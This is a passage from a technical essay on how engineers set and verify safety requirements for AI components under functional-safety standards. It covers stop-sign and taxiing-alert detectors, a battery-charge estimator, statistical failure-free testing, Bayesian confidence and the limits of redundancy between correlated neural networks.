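Engineers derive the 95% requirement from the number of stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. They divide this by the number of signs the car is likely to meet over that distance, which gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. To use invented figures, if the car may miss one sign in 100,000 miles and meets 10,000 signs over that distance, it may miss one sign in 10,000. Because the camera films each sign many times, the engineers also decide how many detections the car needs before it acts, and from that they work out the share of frames in which the model must detect the sign. The 80-metre distance depends on the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road surface.

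Hawkins does not give the permissible number of missed signs or the number of detections needed, so nobody can check whether 95% is strict enough. Nobody can derive those numbers from the ASIL either, because ISO 26262 sets numerical targets only for random hardware failures.

False detections matter because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. This requirement is ambiguous, but it presumably means that the model must correctly report "no sign" in more than 99% of frames without one. At ten frames a second, an error rate of 1% still produces a false detection every ten seconds on average. The car therefore has to wait for several detections before it brakes, which gives it less time to respond to real signs.

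### A single score for several requirements

The next step converts the three requirements on the AI system into a measure that developers can use in training. Hawkins chooses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines three things:

- precision, the share of reported signs that are real
- recall, the share of real signs that the model finds
- the overlap between the box the model draws around a sign and the correct box

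A single score makes models easy to compare, but it can hide the error that matters most. A model that finds 90% of the stop signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of about 0.90, so it passes the threshold. But it misses 10% of the signs, and the requirement on the AI system allows only 5%. The threshold would be adequate only if most of the misses were beyond 80 metres. This is why Hawkins requires developers to justify that the score satisfies all three original requirements. Reporting recall within 80 metres separately would be simpler.

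The model must reach the score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. The example's data set contains about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. If every combination were possible for every kind of sign, there would be about 74,000 cases to cover, which is more than the number of images.

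The images came from German roads, so the developers removed signs that do not apply in the UK. This satisfies the requirement to use only UK signs, but it does not add British signs that do not exist in Germany. The developers also merged rare wildlife warnings into one class, discarded surplus speed limit signs, and added synthetic images because too few real ones showed heavy rain. They produced fog with simple mathematical models, and glare and rain with generative AI, then checked random samples for realism. Each change needs its own justification. For example, if the synthetic rain lacks the droplets that collect on a real lens, a model can score well on the synthetic images and still fail in real rain.

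The developers trained many candidate models, starting from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. They kept those that met the requirements on a separate set of test images, then chose the one with the best balance between missed and false detections. To verify that model, people who had not worked on it assembled another set of images, some of which combined difficult conditions such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. The model met the required score up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale.

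A trained model's limitations can also change the requirements on the vehicle. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers who find that the AI system meets a requirement only for some inputs must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Hawkins gives the example of allowing the vehicle to operate only up to a certain level of fog. The model then stays the same, but the safety function depends on something else that can measure how thick the fog is.

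### Why a model's accuracy is not the function's integrity

Engineers can infer little about the safety function from a per-frame requirement unless they also know how the errors are distributed across frames. Suppose a detector misses a person in 1 frame in 10, and a machine has to stop within five frames of the person appearing. The function fails if the detector misses the person in all five.

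If the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵

If each miss makes the next one 80% likely, it is

0.1 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.04

As a PFD, 10⁻⁵ is at the strict end of SIL 4, while 0.04 is in SIL 1. If the detector always misses certain people, such as those crouching, and always finds everyone else, the PFD rises to 0.1, which is too high for any SIL. The detector has the same 90% accuracy in all three cases, so no test on separate, shuffled images could distinguish them.

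The dependent cases are more realistic. Frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same clothes and the same light, so whatever caused the first miss is probably still there. A faster camera would provide more frames in the same time, but they would also be more alike.

Even a correct figure for five frames covers only the model. Failures of the camera, processor and brake count towards the same target.

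### An alert for taxiing aircraft

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a per-image requirement for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards an area closed to aircraft. A camera films the ground ahead, and a neural network checks each image for "no entry" signs. The system then applies a simple rule to the results from 12 successive images to decide whether a sign is present.

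The number 12 comes from the aircraft's stopping distance. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. With 3 seconds for the pilot to react, it needs about 66 metres to stop. The system has to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to reach a decision, enough time for 12 images at about ten a second.

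Pai derives the requirement as follows:

1. A malfunction of the alert counts as minor, because pilots are already watching for signs. It may occur at most 10⁻³ times per flight hour.
2. A fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Halving this, because an average flight passes two signs, gives a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴.
3. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the function fails if the network misses it in 7 or more.
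4. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of failure is

P = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.

The result equals the target when p is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires the network to miss at most 10% of images. At that rate, the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. If its errors were independent, a network that misses one image in ten could therefore support a function that fails on fewer than one in 5,000 signs.

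The confirmation rule affects the requirement as much as the target does. The same formula would allow the network to miss about 17% of images if the system needed only five detections, but only about 8% if it needed seven. Requiring fewer detections also makes it easier for a few false ones to trigger an alert, and Pai's calculation leaves out false alarms. It assumes that nothing at the airport resembles a "no entry" sign, that the camera works, and that images arrive undamaged and in order. Pai accepts that ignoring false detections and misclassifications makes the requirements too optimistic.

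Aviation engineers do not normally assign failure probabilities to software. Pai argues that a neural network can be given one because the images it receives vary randomly. A network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are systematic, but each image appears with a certain frequency. The probability of failure is the combined frequency of all the images the network gets wrong. This definition is reasonable, but the resulting figure applies only to a particular mix of airports, weather and signs. If the aircraft starts flying to places with older signs, the probability changes even though the network is the same.

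Pai also concedes that successive images are not independent, and concludes that engineers may use the formula to set requirements but not to verify them. Pai defends this use by arguing that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, a network that is always wrong, so requirements based on random errors meet the target by construction.

This argument is not convincing. Suppose that one sign in ten is faded, and that the network misses faded signs in every image but never misses the others. It misses the permitted 10% of images, but the function fails at one sign in ten, 500 times the target. A miss rate per image is therefore a useful goal for the developers, but meeting it is no evidence that the function meets its own target.

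Pai also requires developers to verify the finished component against the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, using realistic sequences of images. That test would expose the faded signs if the sequences included enough of them. The test would need many different signs, since a thousand images of one sign reveal little about other signs.

### An estimator for an electric car's battery

Some AI components estimate a quantity rather than classify, and their requirements look more like those on a sensor. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that estimates the charge remaining in a car battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery. The battery can then overheat and, in the worst hazard considered, release gas into the passenger compartment.

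A conventional estimator measures the charge flowing in and out of the battery, the battery's voltage at rest, or both. The AI version uses a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences of data, to estimate the battery's charge from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. A simple monitor without AI blocks the estimate if voltage and temperature indicate danger.

Skoglund and colleagues apply ISO 26262 to the monitor and the other conventional parts, and ISO/PAS 8800 to the model. The model is free of safety requirements only if the monitor can intervene in every type of dangerous model failure. Otherwise, the model must still meet the requirements that the monitor cannot.

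To find those requirements, the researchers started from the ways in which ISO 26262 expects ordinary sensors to fail: a value outside the valid range, a constant offset, a value stuck within the valid range, and oscillation. They assigned the safety measures for each failure either to the monitor or to the AI component. Three concerns remained with the AI component:

- detecting stuck or oscillating values during operation
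- finding stuck or offset values by comparing its output with the expected output for known test patterns
- responding correctly when a sensor delivers readings outside the valid range

This is a practical way to write requirements for a model because engineers already know how a faulty sensor behaves. But it may miss failures specific to trained models, such as a plausible estimate that is wrong only for an ageing battery. The researchers therefore also consider whether the training data represent the battery's actual use and remain valid as conditions change.

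They also tested how the model responds to damaged inputs. In each experiment they fixed one bit of the voltage, current or temperature readings at 0 or 1 throughout a discharge, then compared the model's estimates with those from the original readings. Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimates, followed by current and temperature faults, even though fixing a bit at 0 distorted the temperature readings most. The size of an input fault was a poor guide to its effect because the model gives its inputs different weights, which nobody set by hand.

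Many faults had no effect because they fixed bits at 1 that were already 1. The software scales every reading to between 0 and 1, and in the computer's representation of such numbers, eight of the leading bits are 1. An engineer who tried only a few of these faults could easily conclude that the model was robust.

The experiments used one type of battery at room temperature and covered only discharging, whereas overcharging happens during charging. Skoglund and colleagues did not test the monitor or derive a numerical target for the model. The monitor also relies on voltage and temperature, so if it shares the model's sensors, a stuck voltage reading could cause errors in both. The case study shows how to divide requirements between a model and its monitor, but does not establish how dependable either must be.

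### What replaces the usual software methods

According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those in conventional safety standards such as IEC 61508, so developers have to fill the gap with alternative safety arguments.

Annex A of ISO/IEC TR 5469, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, shows where the gap is by commenting on each of the software techniques in IEC 61508-3.

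| How far the technique carries over | Examples |
|---|---|
| Much as before | Tests derived from limits and typical inputs, fault trees, control of versions and changes |
| To the supporting software, but hardly to the model | Coding standards, restrictions on the programming language |
| In a changed form | A limit on program size becomes a limit on nodes, connections or layers; diversity has to include the training data |
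| Only partly | Formal proof, which is hardly possible for a whole AI system |
| Not at all | Designs that keep no memory of earlier inputs |

The last verdict seems too sweeping, because the network in Pai's example keeps no memory of earlier images. Some of the favourable verdicts are also less helpful than they look. For instance, engineers can trace a requirement to a test only if they can write the requirement down. Annex A's example is "detect all pedestrians", which requires somebody to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair.

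Annex A applies only to class I, so it helps with a deep neural network's libraries and compilers but not with its learned behaviour. For learned behaviour, TR 5469 offers its three-stage principle, covering data, learning and outputs.

One of its examples is a warehouse robot that must stop before it hits something. A neural network estimates the distance to everything in the camera images. Conventional software turns the distances into a three-dimensional view, checks for a safety violation and, if it finds one, stops the motor. The engineers have to ask what the network must do and how that relates to existing standards for safety sensors. They also have to ask whether the training images match the warehouse and whether small disturbances change the result.

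Engineers verify the network by measuring its performance on single pixels, whole images, sequences of images and the complete data set. The measurements on sequences matter most for the protective stop, because they can show whether errors persist while the robot approaches an obstacle. Engineers must also decide in advance how much testing is enough, so that they cannot stop just because they got a good result.

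In a second example, a car with camera-based perception, one requirement on the data is that two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image and a third checks a random 10%. TR 5469 places both systems in class II but doesn't set pass criteria for the SIL of the function, so the engineers have to choose them and defend them in an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

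AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) gives that argument more structure. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published the method in 2021. Its six stages are defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the system. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety case, so a reviewer can trace a claim about the vehicle back to, for example, the instructions for labelling the images.

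The stop-sign example follows much the same order but ends with verification of the model, before the assembled system is tested. That remaining step is essential because only it can show whether the detector, the confirmation rule and the brakes together stop the car in time. AMLAS also leaves engineers to decide how much evidence a given SIL or ASIL requires.

### Scoring a component against a checklist

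The Self-Enforcing Network uses the requirements an AI component fulfils to estimate which SIL it could achieve. Its developers defined 44 attributes of the component and the system around it, such as verification, robustness, hazard analysis, explainability and the number of redundant channels. Experts then stated how far each attribute must be fulfilled for SIL 1, SIL 2 and SIL 3, and described a fourth profile for components unsuitable for safety-critical use.

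Although the tool is a neural network, it does not learn from records of safe and unsafe systems. Each connection between an attribute and a profile has the weight

w = c × v × k

where v is the degree of fulfilment that the experts entered, k is the importance they gave the attribute, and c is a constant. The weights are therefore the experts' opinions in scaled form. A user enters how far a new component fulfils each attribute, and the tool compares the answers with the four profiles in two ways. One calculation adds up weighted matches, and the other measures the distance between the answers and each profile.

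The developers tried four components:

| Component | Result |
|---|---|
| Small, deterministic neural network with built-in explanations | SIL 2 |
| Deep learning without explanations | Unsuitable |
| Deep learning with the beginnings of explanations and hazard analysis | SIL 1 by distance, unsuitable by weighted matches |
| Rule-based program in a system with two channels | SIL 3 |

The small network in the first row is equivalent to the Self-Enforcing Network. The tool rated it SIL 2 even though its entry for hazard and risk analysis was zero. No functional safety assessor could accept that rating, because without a hazard analysis nobody knows what the safety function is or which SIL it needs. The error occurs because the tool adds up its answers, so good scores for some attributes can make up for a complete failure in another, but under IEC 61508 the weakest criterion limits the SIL.

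The experts followed a strict reading of IEC 61508 and gave deep learning a value of zero in the SIL 3 profile. The tool's poor result for deep learning therefore largely repeats their judgement and is not independent evidence against it. The developers acknowledge that the small number of experts may have made the requirements and their values subjective.

A high score therefore shows only that a developer's description of a component resembles what a few experts would expect at that SIL. The description could still be false, the list incomplete or the function too prone to failure. The tool is more useful for finding gaps, because it shows how far each attribute falls short of the SIL 3 profile. In the first example, it clearly marked the missing hazard analysis, which is a better guide to what to do next than the overall result of SIL 2.

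## Can an AI component be shown to meet a failure-rate target?

Besides requiring careful development, which a checklist can record, a SIL sets a maximum PFD or PFH. Engineers can show by testing that an AI component meets this limit if the function rarely has to act, the target is modest and they can stage enough realistic demands. For a function that works continuously, the testing time soon reaches centuries as the target gets stricter. Such testing also assumes that a trained model has a failure rate, which is open to question because IEC 61508 treats software failures as systematic and gives them no rate.

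### Model errors as part of the failure budget

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, by Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, treats a trained model as a statistical model, like a straight line fitted to measurements but more complex. Such a model gives wrong answers for some share of its inputs even if its code is perfect. Braband and Schäbe therefore propose counting these errors, together with random hardware failures, towards the dangerous failures that the SIL allows.

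Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured value. The values in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the system answers "right" whenever the value is above a threshold z. Suppose that calling a left object "right" is dangerous. If the left objects have mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability of this error is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)

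where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

The developers have to estimate m and σ from a sample. To be cautious, they calculate α with the highest mean and the largest standard deviation that the sample makes plausible. Each of these limits has a probability γ of being wrong, so the AI's total share of the budget is α + 2γ. Braband and Schäbe divide the SIL 1 limit of 0.1 equally between the hardware and the AI:

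0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

If the developers knew m and σ exactly, they could set the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. If they estimate these values from 100 objects, they need to set it about 2.56 standard deviations above the mean to stay within the same limit on dangerous errors. The higher threshold makes the dangerous error rarer, but the system misclassifies more right objects as "left".

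Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because the calculation relies on the bell curve being correct. If they divided the SIL 4 budget in the same way, the threshold would be more than 4 standard deviations from the mean, even if m and σ were known. A sample of 100 objects would almost certainly contain none that far out, so nobody could check the curve there. Braband and Schäbe illustrate the problem with four data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. The usual summary statistics for all four agree to two decimal places, although the points in one set follow a curved line and another set contains an outlier.

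Braband and Schäbe end with a challenge to other researchers. Given a set of two-dimensional points, each labelled as one of two classes, researchers may use any method to separate the classes. Braband and Schäbe ask what practically checkable assumptions would make a safety argument for a given SIL possible. In *Machine learning for safety related decisions in railway automation*, Braband describes such a two-class problem as the simplest form of signal recognition, with red for stop and green for proceed.

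Other researchers have also given learned components numerical targets. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* adapts a formula from a specification for safety sensors. The probability P that the output is within a safe range must satisfy

P > 1 − L/D

where L is the highest permissible PFH and D is the number of demands per hour. With the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ and four demands an hour, the component may be wrong on at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of demands, which is the figure the paper gives for SIL 3. Pai's requirement for the taxiing alert is another such target.

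Deciding what else the assessor has to examine is harder. Braband and Schäbe would assess the model like any complicated mathematical model, such as one of a train's braking. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) agrees that a failure probability remains after developers have followed the techniques prescribed for a SIL. But the reason it gives is that a model's design determines how the model learns, not what it learns, which also limits what an assessor can find out from the design. Schäbe was still cautious four years after the proposal. *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems* (Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe, 2024) calls it "quite difficult" to justify the safety of train control that uses AI.

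The budget's arithmetic is valid, because the chance that the function fails is at most the chance of a hardware failure plus the chance of a model error. But nobody can calculate the error probability of a large image network from a bell curve, so engineers have to measure it.

### How much failure-free testing a target needs

Suppose a function has handled n demands without a failure. If its true PFD were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is below p, engineers need that chance to be no more than 5%:

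(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

At 95% confidence, a function that misses the target would pass the test at most one time in 20. If the target is λ dangerous failures per hour, a function that fails at exactly that rate has a chance of e^(−λT) of running for T hours without a dangerous failure, so the test has to last about 3/λ hours with no such failure. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same factor of 3 and shows that it rises to about 9 for 99.99% confidence.

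| Level | PFD below | Failure-free demands | PFH below | Failure-free hours | The same in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* gives 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure follows the rule, but the SIL 1 figure does not, because 3 million hours would support SIL 2.

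A function that meets its target can easily fail such a test. With a PFD of 0.005, which is within SIL 2, it has a 22% chance of handling 300 demands without a failure. With a PFD of 0.001, the chance is 74%. Engineers can plan for this by allowing one failure in 473 demands, which supports the same claim as none in 299. But they cannot correct the model after a failure and continue the count, because the corrected model is a different model.

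Whether the test is practical depends mostly on the mode of demand. The vessel's shutdown function might have to act once a year, so 300 demands would take 300 years in service. Idle time between demands does not count towards a PFD, so engineers can instead raise the pressure in a test rig 300 times within a few weeks.

A continuous function has no idle time for a test to skip. If a trained controller keeps trains below the speed limit, 100 trains running nonstop would take 3.4 years to accumulate the 3 million hours needed for SIL 2, and 34 years for the 30 million needed for SIL 3. A function that responds to frequent demands has some idle time to skip, but the test can still be long. At ten demands an hour, SIL 3 allows an error on one demand in 100 million, so the test needs 300 million demands. A simulator running one demand per second would take nine and a half years, and the engineers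 would still have to show that the simulated demands are realistic.

Realism is also the main difficulty with the 300 demands for SIL 2. A pressure rise is easy to reproduce, but a camera that looks for obstacles on a railway needs to be tested on 300 separate obstacles, with the mix of shapes, distances and weather that the trains will meet. If engineers stage them all with dummies on a dry test track, the result applies only to those conditions.

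### What testing alone cannot do

These limits were known long before deep learning. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of such software because they require far too much testing. For the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the factor of 3 gives 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures recorded as programmers remove faults, do not avoid the problem.

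Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves by itself. Suppose an assessor has no prior opinion about a system and treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After T hours without a failure, the chance of another T hours without one is

∫ T e^(−λT) × e^(−λT) dλ = 1/2

with the integral taken over all rates from zero upwards. A system that has run for ten years without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for ten more.

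Strigini (2021) applies the argument to cars. A million miles without a death are too few to show whether a car would kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles. According to a RAND study that Strigini cites, 95% confidence in a rate of about 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

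Testing the perception system by itself is even more expensive, because people have to label the images. Gottschalk and colleagues start from at least 250 million kilometres driven per road death in Germany. In their most favourable case, one labelled image every ten metres is enough, which gives 25 billion images for that distance. They multiply this by 3 for statistical confidence, by 10 because they assume that people expect more of machines than of human drivers, and by 2 because they allow perception errors to cause only half of the permissible deaths. Labelling the resulting 1.5 trillion images would cost about €1.2 trillion, roughly a third of Germany's 2019 economic output of €3.5 trillion.

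### How prior evidence reduces the testing

The usual reply is that an assessor rarely starts with no knowledge of the system. Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that earlier calculations ignored everything known before the road tests. This knowledge can help considerably if the vehicle's design gives strong reasons to expect it to be safe.

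Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. The assessor expresses it as a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate is, and updates this with the test results. But few people can honestly specify a whole distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only one or two statements, such as "I am 90% confident that the PFD is below 0.001". It then gives the least favourable result that any prior distribution fitting those statements could produce.

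Suppose an assessor has prior confidence θ that the PFD is at most ε, and wants to show that it is below a larger value b. In the least favourable case, the PFD is either exactly ε or only just above b. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that it is below b is

C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.001 and b = 0.01, the confidence reaches 95% after 83 demands, compared with 299 in the ordinary test. With θ = 0.5, it takes 326 demands, so the conservative method needs more testing than the ordinary one when the prior is weak. The benefit comes from being 90% confident beforehand that the function's failure rate is at most a tenth of the target. Decades of records can support such a belief for a familiar type of relay, but for a newly trained network the assessor needs evidence from similar models in similar uses, which may be scarce.

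Assessors can also require only enough confidence to begin operation. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini formalise the common practice of starting with a few vehicles and expanding the fleet as long as nothing goes wrong. They seek confidence that the probability of an accident in the early phases is low enough, which is easier to support than a claim about the vehicle's whole life.

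Prior evidence is much more effective for this purpose. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the system will practically never fail, and assumes the worst about the remaining 10%. After T hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another T hours is at least 97%, rather than 50%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives general results of this kind for the next m demands. However, the prior belief is the only justification for putting the first vehicles into service, and if it is wrong, the people around them bear the risk. Winther and Fredriksen accept that bootstrapping helps to some extent but see limited value in statistical approaches to assurance.

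The prior also determines how much evidence is needed to restore confidence after a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a classifier that decides whether a self-driving car's planned movement is safe. The classifier can raise false alarms or miss dangers. Beforehand, the assessor is 90% confident that the classifier makes at most 1.09 errors in 10 billion decisions, an illustrative figure not derived from an ASIL. After a long run without errors, the assessor becomes 95% confident in a less strict limit. The paper examines how many further correct decisions would restore that 95% confidence if the classifier then made one error.

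| What the assessor takes into account | Correct decisions needed after one error, following about 9 × 10¹¹ without any |
|---|---|
| Only that an error occurred | About 10¹⁰ |
| Which kind it was, with both kinds known to be possible in a good classifier | About 10¹³ |
| Which kind it was, with the possibility that a good classifier never makes that kind | No number is enough |

The surprising result in the last row is logical. If a good classifier might never miss a danger, one missed danger can prove that this classifier is not a good one, however many successes follow. A log that records only the number of errors does not show whether any of them was a missed danger, which makes a cautious calculation too optimistic. Developers should therefore record whether each error was a false alarm or a missed danger.

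### When the tests count for less than their number

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, that each trial is independent, and that neither the model nor its environment changes. All three assumptions are hard to justify for AI components.

To make tests comparable with real use, Salako and Muhammad limit each claim to a narrow set of conditions. Their example is one version of the software driving through a dry city junction with traffic lights, in daylight, at 10 to 15 metres per second. Decisions at slightly higher speeds belong to a separate set. This makes the claim clearer, but a car that operates in hundreds of such sets needs evidence for each one or an argument for combining them. Random samples from ordinary driving also contain few of the unusual inputs on which trained models are weakest. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* calls for separate tests outside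 the training distribution.

Estimating a failure rate also requires someone to notice the failures. If the monitor intervenes and the car stops safely, the intervention may have prevented an accident or may have been unnecessary. Analysts can simulate what would have happened without it, but the answer depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad do not account for errors in these judgements in their calculations.

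Repeated tests of the same situation add little evidence. Suppose engineers run 300 trials of an obstacle detector by filming 30 obstacles ten times each. If the detector always gives the same answer for the same obstacle, they have only 30 independent trials, which support SIL 1 instead of the SIL 2 that 300 independent trials would support.

When an assessor doubts that trials are independent, more successful tests can lower confidence. Salako and Muhammad compare assessors who want to show an error probability below 1%. An assessor who is certain that the trials are independent becomes more confident with every success. With any doubt about independence, the assessor's guaranteed confidence rises at first, then falls, and eventually approaches zero. A poor classifier might also produce a very long run of successes if it stayed in easy conditions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically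 Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assessors can include such doubt in a conservative calculation.

The results apply only until the next significant change. More training, a new decision threshold or a move to a different city can change the error probabilities. Evidence from before the change may still have some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle moves to a setting with fewer adverse situations (9% instead of 14%). After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new setting, the assessor's confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 0.899, and further old evidence has almost no effect. The limit depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, including beliefs about how the two settings compare.

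### Accuracy and hazard rates on the railway

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare the 80–99% accuracy they give for typical AI models with the hourly hazard rates permitted at each railway SIL, and conclude that the models fall short. That is probably correct, but the size of the gap can't be calculated from these figures, because accuracy is the share of images or objects a model gets right, while a hazard rate is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

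A camera system that classifies ten images a second with 99% accuracy makes 360 errors an hour, more than ten orders of magnitude above the SIL 4 limit. Many of those errors would be false alarms, or single wrong images that the system ignores. If instead the complete function misses 1% of real obstacles, and a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the function would miss one obstacle in a million hours. Both calculations start from 99%, but the results differ by a factor of 360 million. Engineers therefore need to know which errors are dangerous, how they cluster and how often obstacles occur before they can compare a model with a SIL.

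The paper also describes robustness certificates, a different kind of evidence. A certificate c for an input x guarantees that the model gives the same answer for every disturbance of x smaller than c. Developers can obtain certificates by limiting how quickly the model's output changes with its input. If the certificate for an input is too small, the system can switch to a fallback or call a person.

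This guarantee is mathematical, so it does not require millions of hours of testing. But it only means that the model's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly, not that the answer is correct. If the model fails to detect a fallen tree, a large certificate means that it will also fail to detect the tree in slightly different light. A certificate for one image also does not show how often the model will be wrong on the railway.

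### Do two networks multiply integrity?

Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. If two networks each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. Engineers could then test each network against the less strict target of one in 1,000. In the most favourable case that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, using two independent networks reduces the number of test images from 1.5 trillion to about 52 million, and using three reduces it to 1.5 million.

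The reduction almost disappears if the errors are correlated. Let p be the error probability of each network and ρ the correlation between their errors, from 0 (none) to 1 (they always fail together). The chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

When p is small, this is roughly ρp + p², so ρ acts much like the shared fraction β in a pair of valves. A correlation of only 0.01 limits the benefit of a second network to a factor of about 100, however good the networks are. The test then needs about 37 billion images.

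Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation for pairs of small networks that recognised handwritten letters or classified simple photographs.

| How the networks differed | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, with or without differences in architecture and starting weights | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate training data, with or without the other differences | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

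Using a different architecture made almost no difference, while using separate training data helped somewhat. For letters, the most diverse pair of networks had an average error rate of 10.4% and a correlation of 0.58. The formula implies that both networks were wrong on about 6.5% of letters, six times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When one network failed, the other also failed in more than 60% of cases.

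The networks' errors coincided most on the images that both classified with the greatest certainty, where the correlation was at or close to 1. A comparator that stops the machine when two networks disagree would miss these errors because both networks made them. According to *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), most neural networks also have no "don't know" output, so they output a best guess even for an input they cannot recognise.

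The researchers then trained networks to make different errors. This brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.25. At that correlation, the error rate still cannot fall by more than a factor of four. These were toy problems, and a camera and a radar differ more than two views of a digit, so real sensors may do better. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

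Butler and Finelli had made a similar point about conventional software, arguing that no experiment could justify designers' hope that separately written versions of a program would fail independently at the extremely low failure rates they needed.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025), from the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, measured error correlations between models in simulations based on real data. It found substantial combined risks, particularly when models shared similar algorithms, training data or a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks). Li, Sarna and Lin expect correlations to increase as more products rely on the same foundation models and public data sets. Models from two suppliers may therefore provide less diversity than a buyer assumes.

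### A transformer with several sensors

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, a 2026 proposal from the Technical University of Munich, illustrates the difference between having several sensors and having independent channels. It would build redundancy into a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Separate encoders convert camera images, lidar measurements and depth maps into a common numerical form. The network combines the converted data, and decoders produce results such as driving commands or the positions of other vehicles. If one sensor fails, the others still supply information.

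The researchers compare the separate encoders to the independent elements of ASIL decomposition, and they compare the combining step to a vote between redundant channels. Neither comparison holds without further evidence. In a vote, each channel produces its own answer, so a faulty channel can be detected when it disagrees with the others. Here the sensors contribute to one combined representation, and a plausible but wrong contribution can distort it without causing a disagreement that would reveal the fault. The decoders are also shared, so a decoder error affects the result whichever sensors are working.

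The two sensors are even less independent in the described implementation, which projects the lidar points onto the camera image, fills in the gaps and passes the combined data to a single Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. A calibration error between camera and lidar could corrupt the combined data, and the same learned parameters process the data from both sensors. If a single network combines all the sensors, engineers can only test it directly, as one component, according to Gottschalk and colleagues. By that reasoning, having two sensors does not reduce the amount of testing this implementation needs.

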